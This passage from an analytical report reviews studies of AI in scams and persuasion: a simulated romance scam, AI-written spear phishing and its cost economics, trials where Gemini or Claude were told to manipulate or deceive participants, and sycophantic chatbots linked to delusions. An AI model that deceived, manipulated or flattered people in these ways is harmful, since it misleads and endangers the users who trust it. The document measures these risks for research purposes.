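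The volunteers trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, but for reliability it was small enough that chance could explain it. Volunteers also sent the AI 70–80% of their messages, and one said it made him feel "heard and understood". When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, although hardly any had stayed suspicious during the week.

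On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers, or ten people, and the humans persuaded 18%, or four. Gressel and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference, and the result would depend on how many people agreed to both requests. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

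The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game respectively, and told different stories about them, so part of the gap could reflect which app people wanted. Many people who would install a free app as a favour would refuse to send a stranger $50,000, and it is quite possible that the AI's advantage would shrink or disappear once money was involved.

The weakest part of the comparison is the human operators, who were university recruits with six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive, so they would probably do better. Since workers in scam compounds already use ChatGPT, the most relevant comparison today would be between an AI working alone and an experienced scammer using one. The study shows that an AI can hold a stranger's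 interest for a week and get a small favour at the end, which is all that junior staff in a compound have to do before they hand a target over.

### Phishing by people and by machines

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly in phishing, where criminals send messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 people, most of them connected with universities, each received one email. Of those sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with human editing.

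The tie between AI and the experts is less reliable than it looks. A formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with only five of the other 13 (38%). The experiment may therefore understate the AI's advantage over the experts' email. The experts also wrote one email for everybody, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment can't show how the AI would do against experts who tailored every message.

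A much larger experiment did make that comparison. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
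| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |

AI wrote generic emails no better than people did, which suggests that fluent prose alone adds little. Its advantage came from tailoring emails, which cost about three cents each. The human expert did far better than AI but needed seven minutes per email. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that run on an attacker's own computers, so stronger models would probably come closer to the expert.

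In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI tailoring raised the click rate on emails by roughly 70% among staff about whom they found information online. About 6% of these staff clicked on generic emails, with subgroups ranging from 3.3% to 7.6%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate, but this overstates the effect because most of their generic emails went to staff about whom they found no information, and they couldn't tailor emails for those staff.

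AI-written phishing can overtake human-written phishing without fooling a larger share of people. The security training company Hoxhunt sends simulated attacks to its clients' employees. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* reports that in 2023 human-written attacks fooled 4.2% of recipients and AI-written ones 2.9%. By March 2025 the human rate had dropped to 2.25%, while the AI rate had barely changed, at 2.78%, according to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). Hoxhunt sells protection against such attacks, and all the recipients were its trainees.

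Studies that ask people to rate emails are further from real fraud. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. But such archives consist largely of emails that somebody recognised as phishing, so the most convincing human-written ones may be missing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers judged AI-written emails containing increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. More detail made the emails slightly more convincing on average, by 2.4 points out of 100 for each of four levels, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The study included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more often than people do.

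AI can also prevent fraud, which belongs in term B of the working formula. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten could still pass that test. Most people don't have such a filter yet. The German university's existing filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails.

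### The same victims or new ones

Even if AI does a scammer's job as well as a person, it may not increase the harm to victims. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year with 100 workers, then replaces them all with AI and keeps deceiving the same people. Every dollar it steals now comes through AI, but the victims lose no more than before. The gang keeps more of the money. If it released trafficked workers, total harm could even fall, although it might equally put them to other work.

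Now suppose the gang keeps its workers and uses AI to contact people it used to ignore. These people lose another $3 million, all of which is new harm. In both cases the gang would say that AI had transformed its business, and we could not distinguish the two cases by counting scams that involve AI.

Criminals ignore some people because the cost of approaching them exceeds the likely takings multiplied by the chance of success. For spear phishing, Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack brings in $136, that a human expert spends half an hour on each email, and that an AI system needs one minute of human attention per email. At the world's average wage, a human-written email then costs about $1.14 and an AI-written one about 9 cents.

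If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, an email earns about $1.73 on average, and both methods make a profit. If only 0.6% do, it earns about 44 cents, so the human expert loses money on average while the AI still makes 35 cents per email. Cheap AI therefore exposes people in the lower-rate group to tailored attacks, which they used to be safe from because they weren't worth half an hour of anyone's time.

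The model is rough because Heiding and colleagues borrowed the payment rates from legitimate online marketing and left out the work of turning a click into money. They also assume that even an ordinary spam email takes 15 minutes to prepare, although a spammer can write one message and send it to a million people. Spammers were therefore already emailing unpromising targets at almost no cost. AI lowers the cost of tailored emails and, above all, of long conversations.

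That makes romance-baiting the more worrying case. Gressel and colleagues found that workers drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or remain sceptical, because building trust takes weeks. An AI could keep chatting with all of them. But if senior staff still have to take the money, they can handle only a limited number of victims, and a larger pool of targets might mainly help them choose richer ones. Losses would then rise without much change in the number of victims.

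For now, the insiders' accounts are somewhat better evidence that AI helps gangs reach new victims than that it replaces workers. They said AI cost more than trafficked labour, which gives gangs little reason to replace workers with it, and they were using it to write to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. But some gangs might otherwise have recruited or trafficked speakers of those languages, so not every victim they reach through translation is new.

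The two explanations predict different things.

| What to measure | If AI replaces workers | If AI reaches new people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Little change | Rises |
| Average loss | Little change | Falls, if the new victims are poorer |
| Victims' languages and countries | Little change | Become more varied |
| Number of scam workers | Falls | Stays level or grows |

The FBI's totals don't clearly match either column. Complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532, which would fit new victims. But the average loss also rose, by about 7%, which would not fit if the new victims were poorer. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the AI-labelled losses, by AARP's figures, and 37% of all losses, so there is little sign that AI has shifted fraud towards a different age group. All these numbers also depend on who complains.

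Records that police seize from scam compounds would be much better evidence. They could show how many people each worker contacted before and after the gang adopted AI, how many of those people the workers stopped pursuing, and how much money the rest lost. Researchers would need to combine these records with yearly public surveys that include people who were approached but paid nothing, and that record which language the scammer used to contact them.

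Chatbots became fluent in some languages earlier than in others, which could also provide a natural experiment. If fraud rose first among speakers of the languages that chatbots learned first, AI probably helped scammers reach them. Researchers would still have to check whether fraud fell elsewhere at the same time, since a gang that switches from Chinese speakers to Spanish speakers may not defraud more people overall.

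## Comparing AI with human persuaders, and what personalization adds

A chatbot can do more harm than a human persuader by reaching more people or by convincing a larger share of those it reaches. To measure how convincing it is, researchers can ask people what they think, randomly assign some of them to talk to an AI, and then ask everyone again. The effect is the average change in the AI group minus the average change in a comparison group, so it depends heavily on what the comparison group did instead.

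### Choosing the comparison

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and several kinds of people argue for political positions in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat about something else. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public moved them, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did.

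A written text is the natural comparison for people who would otherwise have read a web page. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that GPT-4o moved political opinions 2.9 points further in conversation than through a 200-word message, an increase of 41%. Researchers can also compare two versions of an AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did this with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw on-screen warnings about its manipulative tactics moved 78% less towards that aim than those who did not. This shows how much a warning helps, but not whether the chatbot was more dangerous than a human adviser with the same aim.

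Without the AI, a person might have met either a human persuader or nobody. The effect that AI adds is therefore:

added effect = A − q × H

The influence AI adds is A − qH, where A is the effect of the AI compared with no persuasion, H is the effect of a human persuader, and q is the chance that the person would have met one. In the comparison with debaters, A is 12.9 points and H is 8.3. If everyone would have met a debater anyway, the AI adds 4.6 points. If only one person in ten would have, it adds 12.1. Few people meet a skilled recruiter on any given evening, so AI could add a lot of influence even if it persuaded no better than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can work out the net effect on society without knowing how often AI displaces other persuasion.

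### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared conversations with an AI model to reading slanted text. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the 10,101 participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions included manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other set a similar goal but prohibited inventing facts or deceiving anyone.

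The stakes were small. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to bet a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left people groggy and a slower one with few side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate to a campaign group.

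Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the AI or the cards favoured. They report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change with the AI to the odds with the cards. The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio of 1 means the AI did as well as the cards.

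| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
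| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

*The 95% range of uncertainty excludes 1.

Among people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the favoured fund, 49% strengthened their preference after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 17% after reading the cards. That is about a threefold increase, so the largest ratio, 4.76, does not mean that nearly five times as many people changed.

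The manipulative version of the AI strengthened beliefs in 59% of people in health, 56% in public policy and 49% in finance. The ratios reverse that order, making the AI look strongest in finance and almost harmless in health, because the cards strengthened beliefs in 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance. The same AI can therefore look dangerous or safe, depending on how persuasive the comparison is. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and the finance cards like analysts' opinions, and people may trust other customers more than analysts.

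On health, the chatbot version told not to deceive strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

In the public policy conversations, another language model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version and 8.8% from the other, but the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt those around them were associated with more change. The percentages are rough because the checking model correctly classified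 only 57% of a set of deliberately difficult examples.

Manipulation may sometimes make an AI more persuasive. In health, 55% of people switched sides after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the other version. Pressure may not explain that gap, though, because the other version was told not to deceive anyone.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they can't show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than another. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on the topics of health and public policy, but that may have been true whether they talked to the AI or read the cards.

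### Against paid and skilled persuaders

Cards can't reply to the reader, so they are a poor stand-in for a recruiter. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to steer others towards right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same task. The quiz-takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Deception by Claude cut that to 55% and deception by a human to 62%, so Claude reduced accuracy by about twice as much.

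Claude's lead shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question of the quiz to roughly 4 on the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its later advice less often, 61% of the time instead of 73%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way didn't affect how often people followed that person's later advice. This protection depends on recognising a falsehood, so it may not help somebody who badly wants the falsehood to be true, as Ms. A did.

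In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or the AI. Overall, people did not follow DeepSeek significantly more often than they followed humans, but they did choose its wrong answers more often (35%, compared with 28% for humans).

Earlier trials differ on whether language models or people are more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found almost no average difference between the two (0.02 standard deviations). The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular chatbot is.

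The debaters who faced newer models in the trials by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues were much stronger opponents than the quiz persuaders. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them but improved by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

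The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a similar length and pace. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

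A chatbot that poses as a lover or a broker has to type like a person, so it would lose most of this advantage. An openly artificial chatbot could keep it and show a user a large amount of apparent evidence for a conspiracy. But supplying many facts is probably less useful for winning affection. In the seven-day scam study, the AI outperformed human operators most clearly on emotional trust.

Canvassers from a British fundraising firm were the closest these trials came to professional recruiters. They had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The AI shifted political opinions 5.9 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence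 more.

The canvassers had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, which probably put them at a disadvantage because they were used to talking. None of these trials tested the in-person persuasion a cult recruiter can use, such as introducing someone to friendly members and inviting her away for a weekend.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud, where a few minutes of agreement can be enough, than for a cult, which has to keep its members.

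A more persuasive chatbot could produce more cases without making the average case any worse, so the ratio of the AI's 12.9 points to the debaters' 8.3, about 1.6, isn't a sound estimate of the severity ratio s.

### Do chatbots agree more than people do?

In persuasion trials, the AI tries to change people's minds, but in many AI-linked delusions it mostly agrees with what the user already suspects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement by comparing how often 11 language models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done.

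On general requests for advice, the human advisers endorsed the person's conduct 39% of the time. The models did so 47% more, which would be about 57% of the time if the increase is relative and 86% if it is in percentage points. The report of the same research in *Science* puts the overall increase over humans at 49%, which fits the relative reading better. The percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the person's conduct in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to these requests.

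Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human comparison figure is zero only because the researchers selected posts this way, and many individual readers may have sided with the poster too.

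The human advisers on the general requests were newspaper columnists and the Reddit users whose answers got the most votes. Friends are probably kinder than either, and a guru who wants a follower's money may agree with almost anything the follower says. The comparison is therefore good evidence that chatbots are more agreeable than people who give advice in public, but weak evidence that they are more agreeable than the psychic or the forum of fellow believers that a person with a delusion might otherwise have found.

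In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given an agreeable version ended up surer that they had been right than those given a less agreeable one, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. In a separate experiment, people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% chose to continue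 with the agreeable one.

These comparisons, like those by Kirk and colleagues, are only between chatbots. Developers could fairly easily make chatbots less agreeable. In tests for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant validated users in 78% of its replies about social situations, and telling it to be objective cut that to 50%.

### What tailoring adds

Personalization could make AI more manipulative in at least two ways. A model can tailor a message to a profile of its reader, or it can use what it learns about a person over weeks of conversation. Researchers seem to contradict one another about personalization partly because they test different forms of it.

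Matz and colleagues (2024) tested messages matched to a person's psychological profile, and Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested debates in which GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied daily advice on relationships. Kirk and colleagues varied both memory and warmth in their four-week trial.

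| Study | What the AI knew | Setting | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality or political outlook | Single message | Untailored AI message | More persuasive, with some effect on willingness to pay |
| Salvi and colleagues | Details such as age, education and politics | Short debate | Human opponent | AI more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not a tie |
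| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Initial opinion and the reasons for it, in some tests also demographic details | Conversation of about 9 minutes | Same kind of AI without the information | 0.43 points more persuasive |
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | Answers to a long survey, or summaries of earlier chats | Five daily conversations | Same AI with neither | Repeated use affected closeness more than personalization did |
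| Kirk and colleagues | Earlier chats | Four weeks | Same AI without memory | No effect on enjoyment or mental health, but the AI seemed more like a friend |

The writer of a single message can't learn about the reader along the way, so a profile provides new information. In a conversation, people soon reveal what they believe and why, and even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to it. This would explain why personalization helped so little in the trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which compared chatbots that had information about the person from the start with chatbots that could pick it up as they talked. No method of personalization added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts added 2.3 points, about five times the average gain from personalization.

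Salvi and colleagues found a larger advantage partly because they compared GPT-4 with people. Without the personal details, GPT-4's lead over human debaters was small enough to be due to chance. Human debaters given the same details did no better than those without them, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them.

People's opinions on a policy are also a poor measure of how a companion chatbot might influence them over several weeks. The 992 participants in *Tailored to you* talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They came to feel closer to it and to see it as more competent and useful, mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by an agreeable chatbot even though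 it had no memory of earlier conversations.

A chatbot may therefore come to feel familiar even without memory. But these trials lasted days or weeks, and the researchers had reason to keep them safe. In a pilot for *Tailored to you*, the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues instructed every version to avoid this. That was responsible, but it removed from the study one way a chatbot might harm a distressed user.

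Human recruiters and scammers personalize too. A romance scammer spends weeks learning what a target hopes for, and a medium watches a client's face to see which guess was right. In the German phishing trial, people clicked on a human expert's tailored emails more than twice as often as on the AI's. To measure what AI's tailoring adds, researchers need to compare it with human tailoring, because a comparison with a generic leaflet would overstate the AI's danger.

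### A trial to separate memory, agreement and profiles

Commercial chatbots can combine memory of earlier conversations, a tendency to agree and data about the user, and these features can affect one another. *PersistBench* (2026) describes "memory-induced sycophancy", in which a model's stored information about a user's beliefs biases an answer that should have been neutral. Researchers who only switched memory on and off might therefore mistake the effect of extra agreement for the effect of being remembered.

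A factorial trial would avoid this by varying all three features independently. Each feature would be on for half the participants and off for the other half, which makes eight groups (2 × 2 × 2). With 250 people in each group, researchers could compare 1,000 people whose chatbot had a memory with 1,000 whose chatbot didn't. The same 2,000 people would also serve to test agreement and profile data. Researchers could then check whether memory does more damage when the chatbot is agreeable:

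interaction = effect of memory with an agreeable AI − effect of memory with a neutral AI

This interaction may matter most for delusions. A chatbot that remembers a user's delusion could help by gently questioning it, or could agree and build on it in each conversation. A trial of 2,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of memory of about 0.13 standard deviations, or an interaction of about 0.25. The main differences that Ibrahim and colleagues found were about 0.2, and detecting an interaction of that size with the same probability would take roughly 3,100 people.

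The researchers would have to measure how often each version agreed with users, since memory might make even a chatbot told to stay neutral agree more. They would also need a group that doesn't use AI and a group that texts a person. Some of the people being texted should keep notes on earlier conversations and others should not, so that the human comparison also tests memory. The trial should last at least several weeks, with a follow-up months later.

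*Tailored to you* tested memory and survey data in separate groups, so it can't show their combined effect, and it did not vary agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues did vary agreement, but none of the versions they tested had a memory. Combining the two designs would be a fairly small step.

### From a paid session to a cult or a delusion

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five questions for judging such trials: whether the trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics are strong enough, and whether others can check the work. The persuasion trials do well on causation because they randomly assigned participants to their conversation partners. They are weakest on measuring the right thing and on whether their results apply elsewhere.

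Most of the opinions that shifted in these trials drifted back within months, so they were hardly fixed beliefs. A 13-point change in someone's view of a policy also differs in kind from psychosis, and there is no known way to convert one into the other. The finance experiments come closer to measuring real harm, since an investment scam also depends on persuading people to put money into a fund. But risking a $1 bonus from a researcher is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

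The participants and settings differ as well. Researchers recruited adults online, paid them, usually chose the subject and ended the session after a few minutes. Ms. A chose her own subject, had barely slept and was grieving for her brother. Short sessions probably understate what a chatbot can do to someone like her. But paid participants also read messages they might have ignored at home, and no friend was there to object, so the trials could overstate the effect on ordinary users, and nobody knows which error is larger.

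The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The AI's lead over the debaters and Claude's lead in deceiving quiz-takers both meet this standard. Two other findings do not: the drop in social satisfaction with agreeable chatbots (p = 0.022), and the finding that health cards strengthened more beliefs than the non-deceptive version of Gemini did (p = 0.041). Both may be real, but other researchers should replicate them before anyone relies on them.

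In the DeepMind experiments, 6,812 people talked to the AI. Even a flawless trial of that size would miss a rare harm. If psychiatrists had examined everyone afterwards and found no new delusions, that would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 2,300 per session. If chatbots cause one delusion per 10,000 users a year, as in the invented example used with the working formula, a single session with each of the 6,812 people would almost certainly cause none.

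Trials could instead measure common changes that might come before serious harm, such as no longer asking friends for a second opinion, hiding conversations or becoming surer of a false belief after hearing evidence against it. Researchers could measure the same changes in people who join a high-control group or start seeing a psychic. They would still have to follow people for much longer to learn how many of the people who change this way later become ill or lose money.

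## What scale and constant availability add

A trial can measure how one conversation affects a paid volunteer. The harm to a population also depends on how many people have such conversations, how many of them are susceptible, how long they talk and how often someone intervenes.

### From one conversation to a population

Researchers could split h, each person's risk in the working formula, into four parts:

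h = v × t × r × (1 − c)

Here v is the share of users who are susceptible, and t is the number of hours each of them spends with a chatbot over the period. r is the risk of harm per hour if nobody steps in, and c is the chance that somebody steps in before the harm occurs.

Suppose that one user in 500 is susceptible, that these users talk to a chatbot for 100 hours a year, that each hour carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, and that a friend or relative steps in to prevent the harm half the time. Then h, the expected number of cases per user per year, is 0.002 × 100 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000, and a million users produce 100 cases a year. If the susceptible users doubled their hours and the chance of someone stepping in fell from a half to a quarter, the same million users would produce 300 cases.

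| Part | Where to get data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (N) | Companies' user counts, public surveys | Many people use more than one chatbot |
| Share susceptible (v) | Health records, screening questionnaires | Estimates run from 0.3% (schizophrenia) to 28% (elevated risk on a questionnaire) |
| Hours per susceptible person (t) | Chat logs linked to health records, with consent | Companies have the logs and hospitals have the diagnoses |
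| Risk per hour (r) | Patients at high risk, followed over time | Nobody has measured it |
| Chance of interruption (c) | Interviews with patients and families | Families may not know about the conversations |

Multiplying averages for all users would give the wrong answer because susceptibility and amount of use are related. Buck and Maheux found more frequent use among young adults at elevated risk of psychosis. If the average user talked for 20 hours a year and susceptible users for 100, an analyst using the overall average would predict 20 cases instead of 100.

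### How far one chatbot reaches

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, 500 million in March 2025 and more than 800 million that October, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a combined total of 1.2 billion, which may include people who use only the company's other products. ChatGPT's weekly users therefore grew up to twelvefold in about three years.

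A chatbot can give millions of people individual attention at the same time, which no human can do. A recruiter who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 20 hours with each newcomer can see 100 people a year. A trainer who fills a ballroom with 100 people on 50 weekends a year reaches 5,000, but 20 hours of training in a weekend leaves at most 12 minutes of individual attention for each person. Broadcasters reach millions but can't reply to each of them.

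Most users don't want 20 hours of personal conversation. But if one in 1,000 of the 1.2 billion users had that much in a year, the total would be 24 million hours, about a year's work for 12,000 full-time recruiters.

This is not as far beyond human capacity as it sounds. Langone's rough figures imply that about 85,000 Americans join cults each year. If groups entertain ten guests for every one who joins, as the Unification Church did in London, and spend 20 hours on each guest, they already devote 17 million hours a year to recruitment in one country. But recruiters spend all of those hours trying to win converts, while a chatbot may spend most of its hours on a user's job application or quarrel with a sister. The calculation therefore compares how much attention each can supply, not how much harm an hour of it does.

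### Why harm may not keep pace with reach

The best-known argument that more supply need not mean more harm comes from *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown because demand limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already free, plentiful and cheap to make, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that local demand matters more than supply. People's attention is also limited, so most additional falsehoods would go unread.

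Simon and Altay's later paper, *Generative AI and elections*, still judged the concerns overblown on the available evidence. In the earlier essay, Simon and colleagues expected tailoring messages to individuals to add little, and the persuasion trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues support them on that point.

Applied to delusions, the argument implies that most of the harm would have happened without AI, because people who want to believe that they are chosen or watched could always find encouragement elsewhere. It also implies that harm grows more slowly than the number of users. Among the young adults at elevated risk in Buck and Maheux's survey, 90% had already used generative AI by July 2025. Even if the rest took it up, the number exposed could rise by only about 11% (100 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.11). After that, harm in the group could grow only if its members talked to AI for longer, if each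 hour became riskier or if other people stepped in less often.

Chatbot use is as lopsided as the consumption of false news. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used software to search the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for signs such as loneliness, dependence or pet names. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Adding a hundred million users who want help with spreadsheets would therefore add few people who show these signs regularly.

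However, the argument is weaker for chatbots than for false news. Simon and colleagues pointed out that reaching people with misinformation costs more than making it, but ChatGPT already reaches its users because they open it themselves. Their essay was also about material that people see. It set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, which in 2023 was "entirely speculative". Since then, in an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI won more trust than human operators did over a week of texting.

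Not everyone who ends up with a delusion goes looking for one. Olisaeloka and colleagues recount a press report about a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who started using ChatGPT for his son's assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he stopped sleeping and eating properly. It's hard to see what he would have typed into a search engine to find that belief. He may have had an unmet wish to be exceptional, which a self-help course or a conspiracy forum could also have satisfied, but he would have had to come across the course or forum first.

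Sympathetic listeners are also in much shorter supply than false stories. Internet users can already find more conspiracy theories than they have time to read, but many lonely people have nobody to call. If chatbots meet that need, their use can keep growing past the point where the consumption of false news would have levelled off. Much of that growth may do good, because people who want a listener don't necessarily want to be misled.

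Simon and colleagues' argument also concerned the overall effect on what the public sees and believes. A product could leave the average person's beliefs unchanged and still seriously harm one user in 10,000.

### No closing hour

People can make more time for a chatbot by sleeping less, even if their attention is finite. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents took her to hospital after a week without sleep. She was confused, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and had grandiose delusions. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it."

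Five hours every night for three months would be about 450 hours, or 15 times as long as the Stanford encounter groups. A school friend probably wouldn't have stayed up to talk for that long every night. Her parents might have noticed a nightly visitor, but they found out about the chatbot only after she was ill.

The chatbot was one of several possible causes. She had a history of anxiety and depression and a family history of mood disorder. She was under pressure at school, had been rejected romantically, probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder, in which sleeplessness can both trigger mania and be an early symptom of it. So the nightly conversations could have kept her awake, or she could have talked to the chatbot because she was already awake.

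Torous told the Harvard Gazette that when AI does seem to have triggered psychosis, the person has often been staying up all night and withdrawing from other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. This suggests that a chatbot could do harm by keeping people awake, whatever it says. If so, it should be compared with other things that keep people up, such as video games, social media or a new love affair. A chatbot may also tell a user that she has supernatural powers, which a video game doesn't do, but that difference matters less if lost sleep causes most of the harm.

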